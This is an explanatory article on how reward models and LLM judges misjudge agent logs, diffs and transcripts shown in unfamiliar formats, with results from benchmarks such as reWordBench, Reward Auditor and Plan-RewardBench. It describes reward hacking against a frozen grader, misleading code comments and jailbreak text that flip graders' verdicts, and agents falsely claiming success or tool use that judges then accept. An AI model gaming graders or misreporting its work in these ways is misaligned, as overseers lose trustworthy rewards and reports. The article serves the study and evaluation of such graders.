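# Reward models judging evidence in formats they were never trained on

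## What a reward model reads, and what changes when the format changes

A reward model, or grader, is a learned model that scores or ranks an AI system's work, such as an answer to a question, a proof, a code change or a record of a software agent's actions. Developers use graders because much of what people want from AI systems is hard to write down as a rule. It is easier to collect thousands of examples in which one answer is better than another and train a model to predict the better one. Developers trained most graders on short chat answers or written mathematics, but now also use them to judge tool logs, code changes and long transcripts.

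Graders have three main uses. The first is reinforcement learning, in which the language model being trained writes completions, the grader scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring completions more likely (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The second is best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N attempts at the same task and keeps the one with the highest score, without any training. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) used N = 64. The third is evaluation, which includes comparing systems and filtering training data.

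If a grader marks down everything written in a certain format, some of an evaluation's numbers will be wrong. Such a mistake does more harm in reinforcement learning, because the model in training moves towards whatever raises the score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an Atari experiment in which an agent trained against a frozen grader. The grader's estimate of the agent's performance kept rising while the actual game score collapsed.

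### Three kinds of grader

A scalar grader is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It processes the prompt x and the answer y together in a single pass. The extra layer computes the number from the model's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so any information about the text that affects the score must be present in that state.

Its training data usually consist of pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The standard loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the score, turns this into sigmoid(r_i − r_j), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training then minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the grader gives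 to the human choice:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, y_better) − r(x, y_worse) )

If the better answer scores 3 and the worse one 1, the difference is 2, the predicted probability is about 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. Scores of 103 and 101 give the same loss because the formula uses only the difference. Training therefore never determines the absolute level of the scores.

The free constant can also vary from prompt to prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the better item (guessing gives 50%), doesn't change either. A grader can therefore do well on the usual benchmarks even if its scores can't be compared across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold that kept 30% of the answers in one part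 of a dataset. On a second dataset, the same threshold kept 46% to 60% for five of six graders. The two datasets drew their answers from different sources, so some of that increase may reflect a real difference in quality, but nobody could tell how much from the scores.

Pairwise training also doesn't make scores comparable across formats. The two answers in a training pair normally share a format, so the loss has no term that ties the score of a tool log to the score of a chat answer. If the log scores 4 and the answer scores 7, that isn't evidence that the log records worse work. Some scalar graders instead learn from human ratings by minimizing the squared error between score and rating. This does anchor their scores to the rating scale, at least for the kinds of input that people rated.

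A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a piece of work. Annotators, or an automatic procedure, label every step of a written solution, either as correct or incorrect or on a three-way scale of +1, 0 and −1. With two classes, the training loss for a solution of K steps is the sum over steps of

−[ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ]

where y_i is the label of step i and p_i is the probability of correctness that the model gives it after reading the prompt and all earlier steps. The text needs a mark to show where a step ends. Lambert gives a double line break or a special separator token as typical choices. The loss counts only at those marks, and in use the program reads a score only there. It then combines the step scores, for instance by taking their mean or their minimum. This gives a PRM a dependence on layout that a scalar grader lacks: a log with no blank lines may offer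 it nowhere to put a score, and one full of blank lines has steps in meaningless places.

A generative critic is a language model that gives its verdict as text, usually after written reasons. Developers can train one for the job or simply prompt a general model. The judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat evaluation, instructs the model to compare two answers, explain itself briefly, and then print a letter for the winner or a third letter for a tie. It also tells the model to ignore the order and length of the answers, which suggests that judges tend to be swayed by both. Wu and colleagues skipped the written reasons for the generative graders in their study and compared the probabilities of the letters A and B as the next token.

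In pairwise judging, the critic compares two artifacts and outputs a preference. In pointwise judging, it rates one artifact on its own. Scalar graders mix the two, since they are trained on pairs and then score items singly. Pairwise judging suits best-of-N sampling, but it needs a second attempt at the same task, which someone checking a single run of a deployed agent rarely has. Pointwise ratings don't need a second attempt, but they are coarse. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two Claude models rate answers with a digit and averaged ten draws per answer, 27 percent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt still tied for one model and 36 percent for the other.

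A critic also reads its instructions, and changing them can change its judgments. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark of graders for agents that operate a computer, compared two prompt templates on the same runs. The stricter one told the critic to look for redundant steps and identify the first error. With one open model as critic, it raised precision (the share of runs judged successful that really were) by 9.1 percentage points, but lowered the share of runs judged failures that really were failures by 4.4 points. The template therefore mostly changed how strictly the critic defined success. *Libra* (2025), by contrast, reports that one model became substantially better at catching incorrect solutions when the template had it work out its own answer before comparing.

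### One booking, five renderings

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a meeting room for 12 March. The agent books it for 21 March and reports success. Before a grader can judge this, a program has to turn it into text. The exact text it produces is the rendering, and the same event can be rendered in many ways.

| Rendering | What the grader receives |
|---|---|
| Chat answer | The request, then "I have booked the room for 21 March. Anything else?" |
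| JSON tool log | The request, then `{"tool": "book_room", "date": "2026-03-21", "status": "ok"}` and a closing "Booking complete" |
| Transcript with three speakers | The user asks for the 12th; a clerk offers the agent "the twenty-first"; the agent accepts and tells the user that everything is arranged |
| Diff to a bookings file | `+ 2026-03-21, room 4, Okafor` |
| Two-line summary | "The user asked for a meeting room. The agent booked one and confirmed." |

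The error is easy to see in the chat answer because the request has one date and the reply has another. The JSON log (JSON is a text format of labelled values that programs exchange) has the same two dates, with an "ok" beside the wrong one. That "ok" means only that the booking system accepted the call. In the transcript, the grader must also keep track of who said what, because the clerk introduced the wrong date and the agent didn't correct it. The diff, a list of lines added to or removed from a file, shows the date but not the request, so the booking looks correct unless someone attaches the request. The summary doesn't show the error because it contains no dates.

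The renderings differ in four ways, and usually in several at once. If a grader catches the error in the chat answer and misses it in the other four renderings, that does not by itself show that it cannot handle the new formats.

Surface form is the arrangement of the text, including features such as braces, speaker names and plus signs. Rewriting the chat answer as JSON, with the same content down to the dates and closing remark, would change only its surface form. A format shift is a difference between the training renderings and the new ones, and in the narrow sense it is a change in surface form alone.

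Format and subject matter are often correlated. Real diffs are mostly about software, and real tool logs are full of file paths and database queries. A reward model that does badly on diffs may be weak on programming, in which case rewriting the diff as conversational prose would not help. Keeping the format fixed while varying the topic tests for this, for example by putting a room booking and a database migration in the same JSON fields.

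The log in the table is one line long, but a trajectory, the full record of an agent's run, can contain hundreds of calls, most of them irrelevant to the error. Length also affects scores, though its effect is hard to isolate. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a set of prompts into a longer and a shorter half and compared average scores across seventeen graders. Every grader scored answers to the longer prompts lower, by 0.21 to 0.73 standard deviations, while the human ratings differed by only 0.06. But many of the longer prompts were conversations with several turns. Among single-turn prompts, the gap was smaller for fourteen of the seventeen graders, so part of the apparent effect of length came from the multi-turn structure.

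Lost information is a different problem, because no grader can make up for it. If the agent books the right date in a second run, a summarizer that leaves out dates still gives both runs the same two lines. A scalar grader then gives both the same score, so its pairwise accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed chance, however well it is trained. Partial losses also change scores. For 163 multi-turn prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored the final answer, showing the grader only the user's last message as context. The scores moved by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations on average, depending on the grader. Some of that movement is surely legitimate, since an answer can look better or worse without the earlier conversation.

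### How an unfamiliar rendering misleads a grader

One way a grader can fail is by relying on a cue that went with quality in familiar data but means nothing elsewhere. Wu and colleagues found a clear example in RewardBench, the standard benchmark for graders. In all of its mathematics pairs, the better solution puts its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the worse one puts it under the heading "Answer". A grader could score well there by looking for the box, and several lost accuracy when Wu and colleagues swapped the two layouts. Length is a more common cue, because people often prefer longer answers. Training sets for graders are also fairly small, since human judgements are expensive, which makes such shortcuts easier to learn. Outside the training format, the cue may be missing, leaving the grader with less information, or it may still be present but favour the worse response. A grader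 that has learned to reward a courteous, confident close may score the booking agent's report too highly because it ends with one.

Chat templates can also change the format, though less visibly. Language models take in one continuous string of tokens, so a piece of code called the chat template wraps every message in special markers that show where it starts and ends and whether the system, the user or the assistant wrote it. Each model family has its own template. *DUET* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, shows the templates of two families around an identical user message. The Qwen3 version puts a start marker before the role name, while the Llama-3.2 version opens with an extra marker for the beginning of the text and puts the role name between two more. Some templates also add content. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) mentions that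 graders built on Llama 3.1 insert a default system message that the evaluator never wrote. Two graders given the same pair may therefore receive different texts.

Removing the marker that closes a message can make a grader much less sensitive to whether an answer fits its prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired answers with the wrong prompts and measured how far the score fell. With the normal template, one 8-billion-parameter grader from the Skywork series lowered the score by 3.16 standard deviations. Without the closing marker, it lowered the score by only 0.51. The penalty shrank for six of the seven graders they tested this way. The seventh did not change, presumably because it uses a fixed text template with no such marker. Removing the start marker hardly affected any of them. The closing marker probably matters because a scalar grader computes its score from the last token, which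 was always that marker in training, so without it the output layer works from a position it never learned to use.

Adding a template can hurt as well. *TOPReward* (2026) uses the probability that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to the word "True" as a reward for robots. It measures the quality of that reward by its correlation with the order of the video frames. On recordings of a two-armed robot, wrapping the prompt in a chat template cut the correlation from 0.947 to 0.269 for one model and from 0.570 to 0.408 for another. These models were not trained as graders, so the size of the effect may differ for models that were, but the template is worth checking for each model.

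The three-speaker transcript conflicts with the template more directly. The example template in Lambert stops with an error if the messages do not alternate between user and assistant, and it has no role for a booking clerk. An engineer can relabel the clerk as a user, which attributes the clerk's words to the user, or paste the whole conversation into one message, where the speaker names become plain text. Either choice avoids the error, but the grader must then judge who is responsible for the wrong date from a layout that may never have appeared in its training data.

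Unfamiliar tokens may also affect scores, though the evidence is thinner. A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, and small changes in spelling or spacing produce different tokens. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single tokens as replies to a question that asked for one word. The rankings differed sharply, even between models from the same developer. In the Llama and Gemma tokenizers, a word with a space before it and the same word without one are separate tokens, each with its own score. JSON and diffs contain far more indentation, punctuation, timestamps and identifiers than chat data, so scores on such strings are probably poorly determined. The experiment tested only single tokens, so it does not show how much this affects the score of a long text, where most tokens are ordinary.

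Truncation is the simplest mechanism and probably the easiest to overlook, because programs that run graders cut the input at a maximum length without an error message. Wu and colleagues truncated the input of the graders they trained to 2,048 tokens, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cut theirs at 4,096, dropping the end. Either limit is mostly harmless for chat answers. But if the booking agent searches calendars for 9,000 tokens before it makes its mistake, a grader with a 2,048-token limit receives only the request and some early searches, and still returns a score. Two runs that differ only after the cut get identical scores. Cutting from the front instead would keep the booking but lose the request, leaving nothing to check the date against. A cut at the end may also remove the closing marker, unless the code puts it back, and that would add the template problem to the missing evidence.

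In 2018 Leike and colleagues listed distribution shift among the main obstacles to training agents with learned rewards. Models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on, yet a reward model has to be right about situations the agent has never been in. They wrote that it was unclear what a principled solution would look like. As a stopgap, they proposed either detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training data until it covered the relevant cases. They also hoped for reward models that would output uncertainty estimates with their scores. They were mostly concerned with new behaviour, which nobody can list in advance. A new format is easier to handle in one respect, because a developer who connects a reward model to a tool log knows beforehand that it will receive JSON and can test it on JSON first.

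## Testing whether the format alone changes the verdict

To find out whether a grader can cope with JSON logs, a developer can take artifacts that it already judges well and rewrite them as JSON logs. The test has four steps:

1. Collect pairs of artifacts in a familiar format, with a label for the better item in each pair.
2. Re-render both items in the new format without changing what they say.
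3. Score both versions of every pair with the same grader and the same settings.
4. Report how far pairwise accuracy fell and what share of the verdicts flipped, meaning that the grader preferred one item in the old format and the other item in the new one.

The same bookings appear in both versions, so a difference in subject matter can't explain the result, though a difference in length or information still could.

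The share of verdicts that flip matters because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure. In one test, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of both Python programs, and a scalar grader's accuracy rose from 70% to 91%. The comments contain no information about which program works, so the rise is as much a sign of sensitivity to form as a fall would be.

The test compares rankings because a raw score can change for good reasons. Quotation marks around an answer don't change its meaning, but they look odd, and Wu and colleagues accept that a grader might fairly deduct something for them. If both answers have the marks, the deduction applies to both and the ranking should stay the same. However, some transformations that hardly affected accuracy still changed the raw scores a lot, which could destabilize reinforcement learning, especially if one training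 run mixes formats.

### What counts as the same meaning

*Preference instability* is the name that *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives to verdicts that flip under a harmless rewrite, and its definition of "harmless" has two parts. The rewritten responses must keep the substantive content of the originals, and people must still prefer the same response. If h is the reward that a human would assign, x the prompt, and a tilde marks the rewritten text, the second condition is

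h(x, y_better) > h(x, y_worse) and h(x̃, ỹ_better) > h(x̃, ỹ_worse)

The second inequality is a claim about people, and testers seldom check it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did, by comparing Markdown answers with plain prose of identical content. On 30 pairs, four of five language-model judges chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The study is small, but the gap is wide. Without the human figure, one could argue that Markdown is easier to read and that the judges were right to reward it.

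A language model that paraphrases an answer can change its content by accident, as Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A script that copies the same fields into a new layout avoids this, so a conversion from chat to JSON is easier to trust than a paraphrase. The conversion can still add information. A real JSON log of the room booking, for example, has a status field with the value "ok", which has no equivalent in the chat answer.

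### reWordBench

Wu and colleagues built the largest early test of this kind by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench. Some come from fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a random web link. Others imitate natural noise, including typos, paraphrases and characters from other alphabets that look like Latin letters. The rest target mathematics, code or safety questions. They tested the ten leading public graders as of December 2024. Seven were scalar graders with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were generative graders with 8 or 70 billion. The table gives the percent accuracy of four of them before and after selected transformations.

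| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | InternLM2 20B (scalar) | Skywork-Reward 27B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around prompt and answers | 91 → 92 | 92 → 91 | 79 → 77 | 95 → 95 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 83 → 68 | 92 → 82 |
| Lookalike characters | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 83 → 63 | 92 → 59 |
| Mathematics: final-answer layouts swapped | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 91 → 71 | 97 → 83 |
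| Python: minified code | 93 → 91 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 62 | 99 → 96 |
| Python: "# bad" on both programs | 93 → 93 | 96 → 94 | 80 → 60 | 99 → 99 |
| Python: "# bad" on the better, "# good" on the worse | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 80 → 39 | 99 → 42 |

In the mathematics row, the correct solutions swapped their LaTeX box for the "# Answer" header of the wrong ones, which got the box instead. The reasoning and answers stayed the same, but the 8-billion-parameter Skywork grader's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. Correct solutions lost reward without the box and wrong ones gained reward with it, as expected if the box had been earning credit. An accuracy of 73% is still far above guessing, so the grader did not rely only on the box, and InternLM2 apparently did not rely on it at all.

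The swap is harsher than an ordinary change of format because it makes the old cue point to the wrong answer. A move to JSON would more likely remove the cue from both items. Putting both final answers under the same header would test that milder case.

The same distinction explains most of the spread in the Python rows. Minification shortens variable names and strips unneeded spaces without breaking the program, and it makes both programs equally hard to read. It lowered accuracy by no more than two points for six of the ten graders, although the 27-billion-parameter Skywork grader lost 18. Labelling both programs "# bad" also had mostly mild effects. But when each line of the better program was labelled "# bad" and each line of the worse one "# good", nine of the ten graders fell below 60% accuracy, most of them well below chance. Wu and colleagues describe such changes as ranking-preserving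 because comments do not affect what code does, but applying these misleading labels requires knowing which program is better. The result is therefore a warning about adversarial text in code, but a poor estimate of the effect of an honest change of layout.

Generative graders were also brittle. The layout swap lowered the 70-billion-parameter Skywork critic's score by 14 points, and lookalike characters lowered it by 32 or 33. On safety questions, another 70-billion-parameter generative grader fell from 91% to 12% when one jailbreak text preceded the question, and to 8% with a different one. None of these graders wrote out reasons, so the results may not apply to critics that reason at length.

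Leaderboard position did not reliably predict robustness either. Of the seven scalar graders, the one with the best accuracy on the original data lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Srivastava and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark and found a similar gap in graders they had trained themselves. An ordinary grader built on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 80.6% on RewardBench and averaged 60.0% across the transformed versions. Both teams then reduced the drop by changing the training data, one of them using paraphrases.

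### An invented example, with the statistics

In this invented example, a developer has 400 labelled pairs of room bookings. A grader picks the better booking in 360 pairs when the bookings are shown as chat text, and in 312 when the same bookings are shown as JSON logs.

| | Right as log | Wrong as log |
|---|---|---|
| Right as chat | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong as chat | 12 | 28 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 78%, and 72 of the 400 verdicts flip, or 18%. McNemar's test checks whether the fall could be noise. It ignores the 328 pairs whose verdict did not change and looks only at the 72 that did. If the format had no systematic effect, a changed verdict would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, so about 36 of each should turn up. The statistic is

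(60 − 12)² / (60 + 12) = 2304 / 72 = 32

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and a value as high as 32 less than once in ten million, so noise does not explain the drop. The 95% interval for the drop is about 8 to 16 points.

Comparing 90% with 78% as if they came from separate samples would ignore the pairing, which controls for differences in difficulty between bookings. The calculation assumes that the 400 pairs are independent. If they come from 40 tasks with ten variations each, the evidence is weaker than it looks, and the developer should resample whole tasks to get the interval. McNemar's test also detects only an imbalance between losses and gains. With 36 of each, the statistic would be zero even though the flip share would still be 18%.

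### Reward Auditor

Accuracy changes only when a verdict flips. A grader that gives the better answer a probability of 0.95 in one format and 0.55 in the other is right both times, though it barely favors that answer in the second. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the probability itself. For pair i, let M_i be this probability, sigmoid(r_better − r_worse), on the original text, and let M'_i be the same probability after a perturbation. The paper defines a grader as *suitable* for the perturbation if its average confidence falls by no more than a margin m that the user chooses.

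The test works on the differences Δ_i = M_i − M'_i across N pairs and computes two numbers:

t = mean(Δ) / ( sd(Δ) / √N )

effect size = mean(Δ) / sd(Δ)

If the perturbation had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The program therefore flips the signs of the differences at random B times and recomputes t each time. If c of the B random versions reach the observed t, the p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). This test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, and Zang and colleagues show that they often aren't. A grader fails when the p-value is below the significance level and the effect size is above the margin m. The definition applies m to confidence, but the decision rule applies it to the effect size, so a developer who can tolerate a loss of 0.05 in confidence should convert that value before using it in the rule.

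Testing many perturbations also makes false alarms more likely. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of raising at least one. Reward Auditor uses a variant of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures it reports. The variant sets a more lenient threshold for groups of perturbations in which real effects seem common.

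Zang and colleagues audited 26 graders under ten perturbations, five of the prompt and five of the responses. On chat questions, 21 of the 26 failed by their count. The response changes did more harm than typos or stray links in the prompt. Translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 graders, synonyms did so for 20, and structured Markdown did so for nine, with effect sizes from 0.16 to 0.91 for Markdown. One Skywork grader became more confident with Markdown, with an effect size of −0.49. The nine graders that lost confidence included Qwen2.5-72B, which was prompted as a judge and told to ignore Markdown and bullet points completely. This suggests that telling a grader to disregard format is not a dependable fix.

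Graders held up much better on mathematics and code than on chat and safety questions. This seems consistent with reWordBench, where general noise did little damage on mathematics and code. Some of the worst drops in reWordBench were on those subjects, but they came from changes aimed at known weaknesses of the grader or the dataset.

Zang and colleagues tested whether failing the audit matters in training. They took five low-risk and five high-risk graders and trained two language models against each, one on clean prompts and one on perturbed prompts and responses. The higher a grader's measured risk, the more often the model from the perturbed run lost to its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.881. Ten graders is a small sample, and picking them from the two ends of the scale makes a strong correlation easier to get, but the direction is plausible. The method needs continuous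 scores, so it doesn't suit a critic that outputs only a letter, for which counting flipped verdicts and applying McNemar's test is the natural choice.

### Newer graders, and the noise in their verdicts

Graders from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, successors to two of those in the table, still reverse their verdicts when responses are reworded to exploit their weaknesses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a procedure that finds the five tokens in each response with the most influence on the score, has GPT-4o reword them, and repeats this up to 15 times until the preference reverses. On a set of harmlessness comparisons, it overturned 41.0% of the correct verdicts of the 8-billion-parameter grader and 37.8% of those of a 4-billion-parameter one. These figures are close to a worst case, because a routine conversion to JSON does not search for the most damaging wording. The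 graders were also right on only 62% and 64% of the pairs to begin with, so many verdicts were probably near the boundary. The worst case is more relevant to reinforcement learning, which does search for such wording.

With generative critics, a flip can also be random, since many of them give different verdicts on the same text. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured this with 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge evaluated an item twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. The effect of the wording is the agreement across wordings minus the agreement on the exact repeat. When one version of DeepSeek V4 Flash rated summaries for coherence on a five-point scale, it gave the same rating 62.8% of the time across wordings and 63.0% of the time on the identical prompt, so rewording added almost no disagreement. Llama 3 8B agreed across wordings 66.8% of the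 time but always gave the same rating when the prompt was repeated, so its disagreement came from the wording.

Averaged over the judges whose repeat runs were reliable, rewording the instruction lowered agreement by 18.1 points on coherence ratings, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the preferred answer and 3.4 on relevance. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that only the first two drops clearly exceeded the two-point threshold they had set for a practical effect. They didn't change the artifact, so these numbers don't predict the effect of a new format, but any format test of a generative critic should include a repeat run on the same input. In the invented example, if a second run on the chat text had changed 20 of the 400 verdicts, about 5 of the 18 points of difference between formats would be noise.

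Two other sources of false flips are easy to remove. One judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) failed to return a readable verdict in about 24% of cases because of a generation bug, while another almost never failed. Counting unreadable verdicts as flips would attribute a software fault to the format, so a tester should count them separately or force the output into a fixed structure. Hosted models can also change over time. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), the same judge's detection rate for some faults differed by up to 54 points between August and October runs on the same inputs. A tester should therefore run both renderings through the grader in the same session.

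A grader can also pass a format test by ignoring both content and layout, for example by always preferring the first item. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) therefore combines layout-only changes, which should not affect the verdict, with changes that make an answer wrong, which should reverse it. In the booking test, that would mean changing the date in the better log and checking that the grader's preference switches. *EST-PRM* (2026) extends label-preserving tests to graders that score individual steps.

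### When the new rendering has lost something

The test goes wrong most easily at the second step, because production systems seldom change only the layout of an agent's record. For example, the pipeline in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) also compacts tool outputs to fit a fixed budget before the judge reads them. If a judge does worse on the compacted record, the cause may be the layout or the missing content, and accuracy figures aren't enough to determine which. *BabelJudge* (2026), a test of judges across languages and agent runs, accordingly treats truncation as damage to the answer, alongside corrupted numbers and missing names.

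If 80 of the 400 invented pairs have logs that run past the grader's input limit, and the two bookings differ only after the cut, the grader receives identical texts and the program breaks the tie at random. The number of correct verdicts on these pairs then falls from 72 with chat text to about 40 with logs. That loss of about 32 verdicts accounts for 8 of the 12 points in the overall drop. The other 320 pairs have 24 losses and 8 gains, so their drop is 5 points and McNemar's statistic is 16² / 32 = 8. The format still seems to have an effect, but a much smaller one, and a longer input limit would fix most of the original drop without a new grader.

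The same thing happens without truncation when the judge isn't shown the evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, a judge that saw only the agent's final reply received identical prompts for some faulty runs and the clean runs they came from. Its paired discrimination (the rate at which it flagged the faulty runs minus the rate for the clean ones) was therefore zero, and changing the reply's layout could not have helped.

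A program can catch most of these losses before scoring. After applying the chat template, it can count the tokens and check whether the two final texts in each pair have become identical. It can also try to read the requested date, the booked date and the speaker of each line back out of the log. If any of these can't be recovered, the conversion has dropped them. To separate the effect of length from that of format, it helps to add a third version, the chat text padded with irrelevant calendar searches until it is as long as the log. If accuracy falls by 12 points in the log and by 10 in the padded chat text, braces and field names are probably not the main problem.

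## Judging tool logs and whole agent runs

Most of the text in a real tool log is not prose. A log usually opens with a list of the tools the agent may call, each with a description and a schema that gives its arguments and their types. The user's messages, the agent's calls, the tools' output and the agent's comments follow, sometimes for dozens of turns.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. A user asks for a drawing that demonstrates a layout. The agent calls a tool to fill a rectangle, but the tool returns an error because the color lacks an opacity value. The agent adds the value, repeats the call and succeeds. In another run, the agent fixes a similar error, then requests the finished image and receives a header with no image data. It sends the same request twice more and gets the same result. Both logs contain error messages, so counting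 errors doesn't help a grader much. The first run is better because the agent corrected its failed call instead of repeating it unchanged.

### Checking the agent's claims against the log

Above all, a judge has to check whether the agent's statements match the tool output. In Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the rubric for planning tasks scores runs from 1 to 5. A run gets a 1 if the agent claims to have used a tool that it never called, or credits a tool with a fact that isn't in its output, even if everything else went well. One or two redundant calls only lower the score to 4.

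Judges can be surprisingly bad at evaluating agent runs. *trajectory-judge* tests them on a simulated support desk, where a program inserts single faults into correct runs. A 14-billion-parameter model told to check each step flagged all 200 faults that left the final reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, and none of the 100 clean runs. It did much worse when the fault was one of four sentences that made a promise with no basis in the log. It flagged one of these sentences every time, but the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. The model could evidently read the log but rarely compared the reply with it, perhaps because the prompt directed it to the steps. An 8-billion-parameter model with the same prompt flagged 99% of all faults but also every clean run, so its verdicts did not help distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

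Larger and newer judges seem to have a milder form of the same weakness. *ParaAgent* (2026) compared the verdicts of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with human labels on 100 tool-use runs. The verdicts matched the labels on answer quality in 89% of cases and on faithfulness in 83%. For the smaller Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 89% and 76%. These were reference runs, so most of the answers were probably faithful, and a judge that approved nearly everything might have scored about as well.

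Logs often include the agent's reasoning too, and judges tend to accept it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 runs of web agents, each labeled by experts. In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened a product from the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge repeated the claim. None of the twelve judges exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs each judge marked as successful had failed. Hand-written rules reached 84% precision but recognized only 56% of the successful runs. One rule rejected a correct answer because it was a full sentence instead of just the name of a national park.

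*CUARewardBench* later reached 89.8% precision on 272 runs of agents that operate desktop software, by requiring a unanimous vote from several combinations of model and prompt. The two results aren't directly comparable, because just over half of the 272 runs were successful, and high precision is easier to achieve when successes are common. The runs also had fewer than 25 steps each.

Some claims can't be checked from the log. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a log may omit environment state that the verdict depends on. In the booking example, only the calendar would show whether someone else's booking had since replaced the agent's. The survey covers judges that use tools to inspect the environment themselves. A judge that sees only the final reply has even less evidence than one that reads the log.

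### From single calls to whole runs

Judging a single tool call is the easiest version of the task. *ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces FC-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,500 such cases. Each case has a list of tools, a request, a correct call and a wrong call actually made by one of 25 models. In 650 cases a parameter has the wrong value, for instance five players where the user said six, and in 403 the model called the wrong function.

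On FC-RewardBench, all six large general models prompted as judges scored above 80%, while most of the eight scalar graders, which had learned from ordinary text, did worse. Agarwal and colleagues had chosen graders whose chat templates support tools, to limit losses from the prompt format. A grader's accuracy on the benchmark also predicted how much it helped in best-of-32 sampling, with an average correlation of 0.84. Another paper called *ToolRM* (2025) built a harder test from multi-turn tasks.

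Plan-RewardBench covers whole runs rather than single calls. It has 1,171 pairs of runs in four families: 484 on complex planning, 361 on recovery from errors, 275 in which the available tools are irrelevant or the necessary one is missing, and 51 on refusing unsafe requests. Both runs in a pair have the same request and tools. Wang and colleagues produced about 70% of the runs by letting several language models attempt each task. They deliberately damaged the rest. Some edits followed fixed rules, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. In others, a language model changed a little of the visible text in a good run and left the calls and outputs alone.

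These methods were meant to produce hard negatives, which are worse runs that look about as good as the better ones. In most groups, length is little help in telling them apart. In error recovery, for example, the better runs average 4,545 tokens and the worse ones 4,462. Safety is an exception. Its better runs average 1,219 tokens and its worse ones 2,233, presumably because a refusal is shorter than a harmful answer.

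Language models also supplied the labels. A panel of models scored each run against a rubric, and a pair stayed in the benchmark only if a separate direct comparison confirmed the ranking. Two people then judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.86 on safety, 0.81 on irrelevant tools, 0.75 on error recovery and 0.71 on planning. People can therefore do the task fairly consistently, but these figures don't measure how well the two annotators agreed with the labels.

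Some labels also depend on very small differences. In one published pair, a parent asks about storms before driving to soccer practice, but the agent's only tools search for wallpapers. Both responses wrongly hint that the agent has other tools for checking the weather. The losing response also asks whether the parent has a preferred weather website, which suggests that the agent can browse. Preferring the losing response would be only a minor mistake.

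The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for seven of the graders. The average gives equal weight to seven groups, four of which are planning tasks.

| Grader | Kind | Planning (multi-turn, hard) | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Irrelevant tools | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | general judge | 68.77 | 73.75 | 55.88 | 63.73 | 69.96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | general judge | 47.53 | 67.31 | 78.43 | 75.55 | 69.07 |
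| GPT-5 | general judge | 45.82 | 69.39 | 84.80 | 69.73 | 68.54 |
| RRM-32B | trained critic | 62.10 | 67.15 | 60.30 | 61.15 | 66.45 |
| INF-ORM 70B | scalar | 65.03 | 69.78 | 58.53 | 66.91 | 69.21 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | scalar | 61.44 | 75.35 | 56.86 | 65.45 | 66.46 |
| QRM-Gemma 27B | scalar | 49.08 | 49.26 | 54.90 | 56.85 | 52.78 |

The best general judge leads the best scalar grader by 0.75 points, which could easily be due to chance with this many pairs. Size doesn't explain much by itself. The 27-billion-parameter scalar grader scores close to chance, while several with 7 or 8 billion parameters score between 62% and 67%.

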